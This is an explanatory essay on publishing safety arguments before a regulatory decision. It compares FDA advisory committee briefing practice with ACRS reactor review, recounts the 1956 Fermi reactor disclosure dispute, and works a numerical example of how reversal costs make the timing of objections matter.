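# Publishing safety arguments before a decision: FDA advisory committees, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and AI deployment

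## How US drug and reactor reviews publish arguments before a decision

Two US regulators publish some of the arguments for and against a product before they decide whether to allow it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, asks panels of outside experts to review certain applications. About two business days before each panel meets, the FDA posts the company's case and its own scientists' critique online. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sends its staff's safety evaluation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent group of experts. The ACRS questions the staff, mostly in open meetings, and then publishes a letter with its conclusions.

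Agencies often publish their reasons only when they announce a decision. The timing matters even if the argument is worded the same way, because an agency can consider an early objection before it decides, but would have to reverse itself to act on a later one, perhaps with the drug already in pharmacies or the reactor half built. Early publication also has a weakness, since a critic with two days to read a draft may get less out of it than one with a year to read the final version.

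Pre-decision disclosure means publishing the arguments and evidence for a decision while the decision can still change, whereas post-decision disclosure means publishing the reasons when the agency announces the decision, or later. Supporters of earlier disclosure hope to gain contestability, the degree to which outsiders can find, state and press an objection that the decision-maker must answer. Early publication alone does not guarantee this, because an agency can publish everything in time and hear objections without having to answer them.

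Agencies may withhold internal advice as "predecisional", meaning that no decision yet exists. This is their standard reason for not publishing early, and the usual defence is that advisers speak more freely in private. The effect is perverse for critics, who would find the advice most useful before the decision, when they cannot get it.

Congress reversed the presumption for advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts that advise an agency but do not decide. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets openness rules for these panels across the US government. FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that, under section 10(b) of the act, an agency must give the public whatever it gives a committee, unless the material is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. The exemptions cover trade secrets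 and personal privacy, among other things.

The same question of timing applies to two documents from other fields, the safety case and the system card. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lays out the steps from the evidence to the claim, so a critic can say which step fails. A system card is an AI developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it when they release the model or later, so it is post-decision disclosure.

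### Which drugs go before a committee

The public sees very little of the FDA's review of a drug application while it is under way. In *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, Peter Lurie, who has worked at both the FDA and the consumer group Public Citizen, describes the advisory committee meeting as the notable exception. Convening a meeting reveals even the fact that the company, known as the drug's sponsor, has applied for approval.

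The FDA has considerable freedom over whether to convene an advisory committee. For a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before, federal law (21 U.S.C. 355(s)) requires the agency either to refer the application to a committee before approval or to summarise its reasons for not doing so. The summary goes into the letter that tells the sponsor the FDA's decision, so outsiders learn why the agency skipped the committee too late to dispute the omission and get a meeting. This has become a practical concern because the agency held only 11 committee meetings of all kinds from January to 6 November 2025, compared with 38 in all of 2024, according to Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

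The agency also tells the sponsor what the meeting will focus on and decides which questions the members will discuss and whether they will vote on them. A critic can still raise a concern outside those questions, but the committee has no particular reason to spend much time on it.

### Who writes the case, and who redacts it

Before a meeting, members receive the written arguments in briefing documents, usually one by the sponsor and one by FDA staff. FDA's 2008 guidance sets a timetable for preparing these documents, counted in business days back from the meeting.

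About 55 business days before the meeting, the FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will review its drug. It explains the focus of the meeting and may suggest what the sponsor should cover. The sponsor then writes its document, which should contain only material relevant to the question before the committee. The FDA asks companies to leave out promotional or misleading statements, such as claims that go beyond a study's conclusions, and may post a correction if a document includes one.

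A sponsor gets four more weeks to write its document if it claims nothing in it is confidential. If it marks the document as fully releasable, it can submit it 22 business days before the meeting. If it claims that any passage is confidential, it must submit 42 business days before the meeting, in one complete version and one with the proposed cuts, and explain in detail why each cut qualifies for an exemption. The FDA responds by day 34 (counting down to the meeting), the two sides argue over the disputed passages until day 29, and the FDA rules on day 28. The FDA presents the extra time to companies as an advantage of openness. This is good design because it encourages disclosure without anyone having to win an argument about what the public deserves to know.

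Much of the material remains after redaction. The FDA generally treats summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols, statistical analyses and written discussion of the results as public, unless the sponsor shows that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. Some of this would count as confidential commercial information earlier in a drug's development, but the FDA holds that the meeting changes its status because everyone involved knows the committee will discuss it publicly.

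The published briefing documents exclude raw data, by which the FDA means complete sets of case report forms, tabulations or line listings. They also exclude the manufacturing process, quality-control records, suppliers' names, and formulation details that are not on the label. The lack of raw data is the most important limit on outsiders who want to contest the arguments. They can check how the sponsor and the FDA reason from the summaries, and can point out where the two disagree, but they cannot rerun the analysis. If a critic suspects that the company left patients with unfavorable results out of a calculation, the briefing documents may support the suspicion but will rarely settle it.

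Committee members see more than the public does, and sooner. Between 21 and 14 business days before the meeting, the FDA sends them both documents unredacted and tells them in writing not to discuss the exempt passages in open session. In the same period, it sends the sponsor the public version of the agency's own document, and the sponsor has until nine business days before the meeting to object to the release of anything in it. This review is meant to protect trade secrets, but it also gives the company the FDA's written critique of its drug more than two weeks before any independent critic can see it.

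On day 7 the agency gives its final ruling on whatever is still in dispute and sends the public versions of both documents to the office that posts them. A sponsor that still objects can go to federal court, in which case the FDA holds back the disputed information and may postpone the meeting until the court has dealt with it. Otherwise the office posts both documents together at least two full business days before the committee considers the drug. The FDA accompanies the sponsor's document with a notice that it "has not made a final determination about the issues described in this document," so that readers don't mistake publication for endorsement.

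### How the window became two business days

FACA sets no number of days. The length of the window is the FDA's own choice, and it has moved several times.

In 1979 the FDA adopted a regulation that went further than its present practice. Under the regulation, which Public Citizen quotes in its *Comments on FDA Proposed Changes to Disclosure of Information*, committee material was to become public "at the same time it is made available to the committee." To the best of Public Citizen's knowledge, the FDA never complied.

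The FDA's drug centre then adopted a looser reading for all its open meetings from 1 January 2000. In *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), the agency interpreted FACA as requiring release "before or at the time of" the meeting, and only "whenever practicable". Handing out copies at the meeting would satisfy that. Lurie credits a Public Citizen lawsuit for advance release, but only later guidance introduced the 48-hour interval he mentions.

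In January 2001 the FDA moved to rewrite the 1979 regulation to match. Public Citizen objected, and its comments contain the fullest account of the dispute, although they give an opponent's version of the agency's reasons. According to those comments, the FDA argued that committee members need the papers as early as possible because the science is complex, while the public version often needs redaction. It said that if both groups had to receive the papers at the same time, the members would have to wait for the redaction, and the committee's advice would suffer.

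Public Citizen answered that the FDA's own reviews, which it wanted most, rarely contained exempt material, since summaries of safety and efficacy are not exempt from disclosure. It suggested that agency reviewers could put their remarks on manufacturing in a separate section, which the FDA could leave off its website. It also argued that the public should have as long as the experts to read a complicated document, since the public would find it no easier. It asked the FDA to release its reviews at least 14 days before each meeting, or whenever the committee members got them.

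The FDA's argument against simultaneous release is a good one, but it doesn't explain the practice of the time. Public Citizen complained that the documents had to be ready for posting seven business days before the meeting but reached the public only 24 hours before it. By then the redaction was finished and the members had long had their copies.

The FDA later made some concessions. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Aims To Boost Transparency Through Earlier Release Of Panel Materials* reported that a draft guidance would double the lead time to two business days. The draft dates from February 2007 and the final version took effect on 5 August 2008, according to the Federal Register notice for FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). The final text recommends that sponsors separate out whatever they regard as exempt, which is close to Public Citizen's idea about separate sections. For meetings on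 general policy, where trade secrets rarely come up, the FDA says it will try to post materials more than two days ahead. The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else, and a critic who receives the documents late has no right under it to a postponement.

Public Citizen returned to the subject in 2024, when the FDA invited comments on how it uses its committees. In *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees*, Steinbrook (2024) asked on the group's behalf for the FDA to release briefing documents five to seven business days before the meeting. He wrote that the documents run to dozens or hundreds of pages, and that people who want to show slides at the hearing must often submit them the day the documents appear. He asked for at least two full business days to prepare slides. Speakers who must submit slides within hours of seeing the FDA's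 critique will mostly present what they already thought.

The FDA's public position has not changed. On an undated questions-and-answers page, the FDA says it intends to release the material at least two business days before a meeting. If it misses that deadline for an in-person meeting, it will hand out the material at the venue and post it afterwards. For a virtual meeting, it will post the material "as soon as possible", which could be after the meeting has ended.

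The lower end of Steinbrook's request looks feasible on the FDA's own timetable, without cutting anyone else's preparation time. The agency's 2008 guidance raises one relevant concern, that documents written too early may miss issues reviewers have not yet identified. This is a reason not to start the whole timetable earlier, but it does not apply to posting sooner after day 7, when the documents are already final. A full seven days' notice is harder to defend, because a sponsor that loses the last redaction dispute on day 7 needs some time to reach a court before the information is permanently public. Release on day 5 would leave two business days for that and still more than double the time for critics.

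### The hearing, the vote and the FDA's decision

The agency must announce a meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 calendar days ahead. Anyone may attend or send written material to the committee, and some meetings have a free webcast. Members of the public may speak during a part of the meeting called the open public hearing if they sign up in advance through the contact person named in the announcement. Speakers therefore learn of the meeting at least two weeks ahead and can see what the two sides will argue two days ahead.

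The sponsor and the FDA's reviewers present their cases to the committee, whose members question them and then discuss the agency's questions. The members often vote, for example on whether the drug works or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the FDA. Citeline's *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees* reports that the agency has complained of a "persistent misconception" that the recommendations are final decisions.

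FDA officials had also signalled that they might ask for fewer votes. Steinbrook of Public Citizen objected that without a vote, both the agency and the sponsor could spin the discussion as they liked. With one, he argued, the FDA is more likely to explain clearly and publicly why it departed from the committee's advice. This seems right even though the vote has no legal force. A nine-to-two vote against a drug is public before the FDA decides, so critics can contest the decision by comparing it with the vote, which is much harder to do with six hours of mixed remarks.

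A speaker at the hearing has a weaker position than a committee member. The members may take up or ignore the speaker's point, and the procedure has no step for the FDA to reply to the speaker in writing before it decides. Someone who missed the meeting may not have the full record before the decision, since transcripts generally appear within 90 days.

### What the Atomic Energy Act requires of the ACRS

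The reactor procedure has a stronger legal basis. Congress added the ACRS to the Atomic Energy Act in 1957, after the government had refused to release the committee's doubts about a proposed reactor in Michigan. Two sections of the act still govern the committee's work.

Section 29, titled *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* in the U.S. Code, creates a committee of at most fifteen members. The NRC's commissioners appoint the members to four-year terms, and the committee chooses its own chairman. It reviews safety studies and licence applications referred to it, reports on them, and advises the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards.

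Section 182b, in the part of the U.S. Code headed *License applications*, leaves the Commission little discretion over which applications to refer to the committee. The committee "shall review each application" for a permit to construct, or a licence to operate, a commercial power reactor or a testing facility. It reviews applications for other research and medical reactors, and for amendments to existing permits and licences, only if the Commission refers them. The committee must submit a report on every application it reviews. The report becomes part of the application's record and is open to the public "except to the extent that security classification prevents disclosure."

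The FDA can approve a new medicine without consulting an advisory committee if it gives a reason, but section 182b gives the NRC no such option for a new power reactor. The exception for secrecy is also narrower on its face. Sponsors can remove trade secrets from an FDA briefing document, while the only ground section 182b gives for withholding an ACRS report is security classification.

Under the NRC regulation in eCFR's *Panels, Boards, and Committees*, the committee may also review generic matters or safety-related items at nuclear facilities on its own initiative. The NRC is now trying to narrow the committee's work with a rule that would concentrate reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) gives the rule's effective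 date as 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

### From draft evaluation to licence

Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, trace the path of an application and measure the time between its stages, using dates from the NRC's licensing pages. Meserve once chaired the NRC, and all three think well of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, so their judgments of its value deserve a little caution.

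After the NRC accepts a company's application, NRC staff compare the design and the site with the regulations, asking for more information as they go. They then draft a safety evaluation report, which gives their judgment of whether the application meets safety requirements. The ACRS examines this draft, which the NRC calls an advanced safety evaluation report. The committee looks at the reactor as a whole and asks whether the main safety questions have good answers, rather than repeating the staff's check against the regulations.

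Most of the detailed questioning happens in subcommittees, which can start work before the staff have finished the draft. The number of meetings varies widely. An early site permit approves a location before a company commits to building there, and five of the six that the NRC has issued since 2000 took a single subcommittee meeting of four or eight hours. The combined licence for two reactors at South Texas, which covers both construction and operation, took 22 meetings. Hermes, a Kairos Power reactor with a novel design, had five meetings totalling about 53 hours, whereas an FDA committee typically spends one day on a drug.

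The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, then considers the application and publishes its conclusions and recommendations in a letter report. For eight combined licences, the letter report came an average of 2.5 months after the draft evaluation was complete. It took 3.1 months for Hermes and 1.4 months for its sister project, Hermes 2, which uses the same type of reactor.

The NRC staff then publish a response to the letter, a step that the FDA procedure lacks. If the letter recommends changes, the staff explain what they will change or why they think no change is necessary. For the combined licences, the response followed the letter by 1.4 months on average, and when the committee had recommended nothing, the staff simply acknowledged that. If the two sides still disagree, the commissioners decide between them. The staff then issue the final safety evaluation report, with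 any revisions from the review. For the eight combined licences, this report appeared between 1.4 and 7.6 months after the letter. For Hermes 2 it appeared after two days, which can only have been enough because the committee had asked for no changes.

After the committee's letter, the NRC still has to complete a separate environmental review, followed by an adjudicatory period with up to two hearings, before the Commission may approve a licence. Based on the figures Bowen and colleagues give for each stage, the letter preceded the permit by roughly four months for Hermes 2, seven months for Hermes, and an average of fourteen months for the six early site permits.

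Those intervals are long compared with the FDA's two business days, but they cover a later stage of the review. The FDA posts its briefing documents before the outside experts meet, so a critic can still try to influence what they say. The ACRS publishes its letter after its experts have finished, when only the staff's response and the commissioners' vote remain. The period between the draft evaluation and the full committee's meeting would be a better comparison with the FDA's window. That period was at most two or three months in most of these cases, which is still far more than two days, and the earlier subcommittee meetings lengthen it for anyone who follows them.

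### Open and closed meetings

The act requires the committee's report to be published but does not require members to deliberate in public. The ACRS opens its meetings because of FACA, which also applies to the FDA's panels. Bowen and colleagues report that over four recent fiscal years, 54.9 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open, 38.4 percent had an open part followed by a closed session, and 6.7 percent were fully closed.

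The reactor committee closes parts of some meetings to protect proprietary information, such as a vendor's test data or fuel design details, which may be worth a great deal to a competitor. It also closes sessions to protect classified or security-sensitive information. The proprietary closures are a bigger problem for outside critics, because the novel features of a new type of reactor are likely to be both commercially valuable and most in need of a second look. The FDA handles the same conflict by keeping the whole discussion in open session where it can and forbidding members to mention what the public may not read.

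People without standing in the licensing case can take part in the open sessions. When the committee met on 3 September 2025 to discuss restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022 and had cracks in its steam generator tubes, residents of the state called in with their concerns. But the staff's written response goes to the committee and covers only what the committee recommended, so a caller's objection gets a formal answer by this route only if the members find it persuasive enough to adopt. This helps a caller whose point is sound, because the staff will find an objection much harder to dismiss if fifteen reactor specialists have endorsed it than if it comes from a private citizen alone. A caller who disagrees with the specialists gets little more than a hearing from the committee, and has to take the dispute to the Commission's own hearings or to the courts.

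### The two procedures side by side

| | FDA advisory committee | ACRS |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Briefing documents, without raw data or trade secrets; later, a transcript | The draft safety evaluation report, the letter report, the staff response and the final safety evaluation report |
| Who writes it | The sponsor and, for most meetings, FDA staff | NRC staff write the evaluations and the response; the committee writes the letter |
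| How long before the decision | Two full business days before the meeting, as a stated intention; the FDA decides some time after the meeting | The letter came about four months before the permit for Hermes 2, seven for Hermes, and fourteen on average for six early site permits |
| Who may speak | The sponsor, FDA staff, committee members, and anyone who signs up for the open public hearing | The applicant, NRC staff and committee members, with members of the public able to comment in open sessions |
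| Who must reply | Nobody has to answer a speaker in writing before the decision; a vote makes a public explanation more likely if the FDA departs from it | NRC staff answer the committee's recommendations in writing, and the Commission settles disagreements; members of the public get such an answer only if the committee adopts their point |

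## The 1956 Fermi reactor dispute and the law that opened ACRS reports

The duty to publish ACRS reports grew out of a dispute over a single report in 1956. In January of that year, the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build the Enrico Fermi nuclear power plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, was responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power.

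*Controlling the Atom*, a 1984 history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, reconstructs the dispute largely from the AEC's own records. Both worked for the NRC, but they write that it did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions.

### What the committee doubted

PRDC planned a fast breeder reactor. In most power reactors, water slows down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them at high speed, and the spare neutrons turn a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also be used as fuel. Justice Brennan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) that the reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. The coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from the centre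 of Toledo.

Engineers had very little experience with breeder reactors. On 29 November 1955, less than six weeks before PRDC applied, part of the fuel melted in EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho. Scientists had been studying its positive temperature coefficient, meaning that its chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter instead of slowing down, as it would in a stable reactor. An operator began the shutdown by the slower of two methods, and the core partly melted within two seconds.

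The ACRS reviewed PRDC's plans on 3 June 1956, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the AEC its conclusions three days later. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run there without danger to the public. It asked for a clear demonstration that the new design could not have an instability as large as EBR-I's, for experiments on how a melting core would behave, and for evidence that the containment building would hold. It could not say whether all this would be ready by 1959 or 1960, when PRDC hoped to start the reactor.

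Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the ACRS's subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that the letter was a compromise between members who disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Brooks was about 95 percent confident that they would, and he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 percent. In a later letter he argued that the one serious safety argument against a licence was the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many of these could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that nevertheless affected safety.

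### Who could read the report

In 1956 the AEC put documents about each application in a public reading room but withheld the ACRS's reports and its own staff's safety analyses. Outsiders had a right to request a hearing before the AEC issued a permit, but they had almost nothing on which to base the request. As Mazuzan and Walker point out, in practice they could challenge a permit only after the AEC had issued it, within 30 days.

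Part of the PRDC report became public because of a dispute over research funding. On 28 June 1956 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking for the PRDC plant on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet approved the plant. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee. Murray wanted the subcommittee to restore research money it had cut, and the report was good evidence that breeder reactors needed more research. He also visited Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. Anderson later wrote that Murray expected the other commissioners to ignore the warning and grant the permit.

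Anderson asked for the full report. The AEC replied that the report was advice still under review, which is the predecisional argument, and that releasing such advice would damage the independence of its staff and advisers. It sent a copy anyway but asked the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential", and Anderson sent it back. On 16 July he gave the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, the substance of the report. When Williams asked the AEC for a copy, it refused and offered him the public documents and a meeting instead.

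Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, had a more specific objection. He said he had misread the letter himself until he discussed it with committee members, and that outsiders who saw it on its own would misread it too. This is a reasonable worry about a short letter that hides a disagreement, but it was a better reason to publish an explanation with the letter than to withhold both.

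The AEC abandoned its position in the autumn, after the commissioners discovered that Price had given PRDC a copy of the report in mid-June. This meant the applicant had the criticism of its reactor for a month while the AEC refused to show it to the state's governor. The AEC released the report on 9 October and told the Joint Committee that its request for confidentiality "was a mistake."

By then the permit was two months old. On 11 July PRDC had amended its application to promise many of the tests the ACRS wanted, and the AEC's staff had recommended approval. The commissioners voted three to one for the permit on 2 August, with Murray against, and issued it on 4 August. The permit allowed PRDC to build the reactor but not to run it until the company had shown that the final design was safe.

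Murray's disclosure had little visible effect on that decision. PRDC already had the report privately, so publicity does not explain why it offered more tests. Commissioner Harold Vance insisted that the permit and the press release use the word "conditional", partly because newspapers and members of Congress were asking about safety. But the AEC's rules already made the permit conditional. Murray asked his colleagues to mention in the press release that the vote had not been unanimous, but they refused.

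The AEC did not clearly override its safety advisers. A week after the vote, McCullough told the ACRS that, in his view, the Commission "has not gone against the advice of the Committee", because it had tied the project to an expanded research programme. He also told Murray at the meeting that his views had not changed since June. The public could not have known about either statement at the time.

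### The unions' challenge

On 31 August 1956, three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to hold a hearing and suspend the permit. They were motivated partly by safety, but they also favoured publicly owned power, it was an election year, and Anderson had encouraged Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers to intervene. The AEC granted the hearing, its first on a contested reactor, but let construction continue. Murray again dissented.

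The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and filled 3,919 pages of transcript. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, could now question ACRS members about their own report. Four of them, including McCullough and Brooks, said they stood by it but added that new information had since become available. The unions also asked for 73 restricted documents, and the AEC declassified 58 of them in whole or in part. In December 1956 Price had warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. The AEC controlled most of the work in the field, and the right to read the report was less useful without experts who were free to explain it.

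The testimony did affect how Congress spent money. During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help. Reuther and Sigal took the ACRS members' evidence to the Joint Committee, which refused to authorise funds for the contract and put $1.5 million into general breeder research at the AEC's own laboratories. The AEC still upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, nearly three years after the ground-breaking.

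The unions then argued in court that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation, because the money already spent on a plant would create irresistible pressure to let it run. PRDC estimated the plant's cost at about $43 million. A federal appeals court ruled for the unions two to one in June 1960, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two on 12 June 1961.

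Brennan's majority opinion held that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until it licensed the plant to operate. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly, and a problem that looked impossible to solve at the start might be solved during construction. PRDC was building at its own risk, and the AEC had no authority to take the investment into account later. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought this unrealistic. Once someone has spent millions on a reactor, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

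Brennan was describing what the law let the AEC consider, while Douglas was predicting how officials would behave, so they could both be right. Douglas's point matters more for the timing of disclosure, because a critic who first sees the evidence after construction begins has to overcome that momentum as well as the argument. One protection Brennan relied on was that the ACRS would have to report publicly before the plant could operate, a requirement that existed only because Congress had changed the law in 1957.

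### The 1966 fuel melt

The AEC licensed the Fermi plant for low-power operation in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release reached the surroundings. The plant restarted in 1970, and in 1972 PRDC decided to close it permanently.

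The accident bears only partly on the ACRS's original doubts. The committee had worried most about a core instability like the one at EBR-I, but such an instability did not cause the accident. It had also asked whether molten fuel could collapse into a critical mass and break open the containment, but too little fuel melted to test this. The accident gives more support to Brooks's argument for a prototype. A loose metal plate is the sort of trivial detail he had in mind, and a smaller reactor at a remote site might have been a safer place to learn about it, although a prototype might not have had the same fault.

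The melt is weak evidence about disclosure because ACRS reports had been public for nine years by then, and the AEC had licensed the plant to operate under the new rules.

### The argument over publication

In response to the permit, Anderson ordered the Joint Committee's staff to study how the AEC licensed reactors. He wanted to know whether the AEC should hold public hearings before issuing a permit, whether it should publish all safety reports as soon as they were complete, and whether Congress should separate regulation from promotion.

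The AEC tried to prevent new legislation. In December 1956 it began publishing a notice and a staff memorandum on the main safety questions before it issued a reactor permit, and it gave outsiders 15 days to ask for a hearing. This was a considerable improvement on the PRDC procedure, but the AEC still chose what to disclose and did not promise to publish the ACRS's reports.

AEC officials gave several reasons for keeping those reports private. The one that has lasted is the candour objection, that advisers will write less frankly if they know the public will read their advice. Price made this argument to the Joint Committee's staff in October 1956. Commissioner Willard Libby added that the AEC might be unable to keep good people on the ACRS if their individual positions became public. Price also thought the reports would be of little use to the public, because technical men had written them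 for other technical men. He preferred to publish summaries that did not identify individual members.

Summaries would have met Libby's concern about names, but they would have left the AEC to describe advice it might be about to reject. Vance, who had voted for the permit, told his colleagues in November 1956 that if the AEC withheld the reports, the public would have to rely entirely on the AEC to judge whether reactors were safe.

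McCullough polled the ACRS's members by telephone. They agreed that the Joint Committee should have the reports it had asked for on two other reactors, but most of them did not want this to become the normal practice.

The congressional staff published their study in 1957. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the staff rejected the objection that publication would make the experts less candid. They considered it unreasonable to assume that the experts would change the substance of their findings merely because the public could read them. The staff also argued that a published report would give the parties to a hearing a proper basis for cross-examination.

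Sigal's questioning of the ACRS members supports the second argument directly but the first only weakly, because the members had already committed themselves in a confidential letter and would have looked foolish if they had abandoned its position in public. It is harder to know what they would have written in June 1956 if they had expected newspapers to print the letter. A committee that expects publication could reach the same finding but leave out an awkward reservation.

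Yet the June letter was not especially frank, even though it was confidential. It did not mention that some members were 95 percent confident and others nearer 50, and Brooks revealed this only when he met the AEC's staff. A duty to publish the letter would not have stopped that conversation. Members could also still speak privately at ACRS meetings until FACA opened most of these to the public in the 1970s. Later research has tested the candour objection with models and experiments.

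The Joint Committee held hearings in March 1957 on a package that included Anderson's proposals. According to the congressional staff, insurers, who would have to pay for accidents, considered the ACRS essential to private insurance for reactors. Charles Haugh of Liberty Mutual called the ACRS's work extremely useful and welcomed a bill that would make the committee permanent. Insurers were less sure about publishing its reports. Haugh's colleague Hubert Yount supported the bill's aims but feared that public controversy over the reports would discourage people from serving on the committee.

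General Electric, which sold reactors, supported publication. Francis McCune, who ran its atomic products division, wanted the ACRS to have formal legal status and its reports to be public, though he asked Congress to take care over how the committee's role fitted with that of the AEC's staff. This is fairly strong evidence that openness would not frighten off the industry, since the company was inviting public criticism of its own products.

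The American Public Power Association, which represented publicly owned utilities, went further. Using the PRDC case as its main example, it argued that residents needed disinterested expert advice to judge a nuclear project near their homes. It said the AEC's resistance reflected a "paternalistic philosophy" that had no place in a democracy. The association was not neutral about PRDC, a private venture, and a physicist who worked for the association had helped the unions list the technical issues for their petition. But its argument about residents doesn't depend on its neutrality, and the treatment of Governor Williams illustrates that argument well.

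### What Congress enacted, and what it relaxed in 1962

The Joint Committee sided with the advocates of publication. Later in 1957 Congress gave the ACRS a statutory duty to conduct reviews and report publicly, as part of the Price-Anderson Act, which was mainly meant to protect the industry and the public from nuclear accident costs beyond what private insurers would cover. The Act also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each permit and licence for certain types of reactor, with at least 30 days' notice. Both requirements were important because the unions had had neither the report nor a chance to use it before the AEC issued the permit.

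The committee was soon working under the new rules. Its *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), for example, is a letter of 5 November on an application to build a 60-megawatt test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) contains more than 1,000 reports from September 1957 to December 1984. Yount and Libby had feared that publication might stop experts from serving or writing reports, but it clearly did not. We cannot tell from the number of reports how frank they were, or whether some good candidates declined to join.

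The law did create a great deal of work. The AEC interpreted it as requiring the ACRS to review every amendment to a permit or licence, so even small technical changes could lead to a full review. In 1961 the AEC's staff and the Joint Committee's staff each published a study recommending that the ACRS consider only new or difficult safety questions.

The two studies differed on who should decide which questions the committee reviewed. The AEC's study proposed waiving the committee's review when AEC staff found no substantial new safety issue, while the congressional study called for a technically qualified body to decide. Frank Gifford, the ACRS's chairman in 1962, told Congress that the committee did not want to check "the thread of every nut and bolt" but did want a chance to review all substantial changes. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, proposed letting the ACRS itself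 decide what to review. He argued that the committee would be a less effective check on the regulator's staff if the regulator made that choice.

Under the 1962 amendments, the ACRS reviewed a change to a permit or licence only if the AEC considered this advisable. Review of new power reactors remained automatic, although some current proposals would loosen that requirement. The same law kept the automatic public hearing for construction permits but dropped it for operating licences. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed the AEC to postpone its definitive safety finding to the operating stage. Outsiders could still request a hearing at that stage, but they no longer got one automatically.

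### How much one case can establish about timing

The PRDC dispute is good evidence that late disclosure can make a right to object nearly worthless. The unions had lawyers, technical help and a written doubt from the government's own experts, but they still spent almost five years contesting the plant while PRDC was building it. If they had read the report in June 1956, they could have asked for a hearing before the ground-breaking, when a delay would have cost far less.

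It is much less certain that an earlier hearing would have changed the decision. The commissioners knew about the ACRS's doubts when they voted, and three of the four thought PRDC would probably resolve them. Governor Williams's own advisers concluded later in August that the permit's conditions were adequate. Congress and some newspapers had known the gist of the report for a month before the vote, so the case is not a clean comparison between secrecy and openness.

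The PRDC case is famous because a commissioner disclosed a worrying report, so we also can't infer from it how often the AEC's other files contained doubts that would have mattered to outsiders. The AEC had already issued two power reactor permits by the same closed procedure, and nobody had protested. Those plants used light-water designs, which experts understood better, so there may have been less to object to.

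## Models and experiments on disclosure before and after a decision

### A worked example of reversal costs

Justice Douglas thought the money already spent on a reactor would make regulators reluctant to stop it. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when a cost of that kind changes a decision.

Suppose that approving a flawed product does 100 units of harm and withholding a sound one does 50. An agency thinks a new product has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. Approving it has an expected harm of 10 units (10 percent of 100) and withholding it has an expected harm of 45 (90 percent of 50), so the agency intends to approve it.

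A critic then raises an objection that increases the chance of a flaw to 40 percent. If the agency hears it before approving the product, the expected cost is 40 for approving and 30 for withholding, so the agency changes its mind and withholds approval. If it hears the objection after approval, it can act only by withdrawing the product, which adds a cost of 20 in recalls, lawsuits and disruption to users. Withdrawal therefore has an expected cost of 50, against 40 for keeping the product on the market, so the agency keeps it there even though it fully accepts the objection.

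The agency should withhold approval if the chance of a flaw is above 33 percent, but once it has approved the product, it should withdraw it only if the chance is above 47 percent. An objection that puts the chance between these thresholds will succeed only if it comes before approval. The gap between them equals the cost of withdrawal divided by the sum of the other two costs (20/150, or about 13 percentage points), so it is wider when withdrawal costs more.

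| Chance of a flaw after the objection | Extra cost of withdrawal | Before approval: cost of approving / withholding | After approval: cost of keeping / withdrawing | Does timing change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 40 / 30, so withhold | 40 / 50, so keep | Yes |
| 25% | 20 | 25 / 37.5, so approve | 25 / 57.5, so keep | No |
| 60% | 20 | 60 / 20, so withhold | 60 / 40, so withdraw | No |
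| 40% | 5 | 40 / 30, so withhold | 40 / 35, so withdraw | No |
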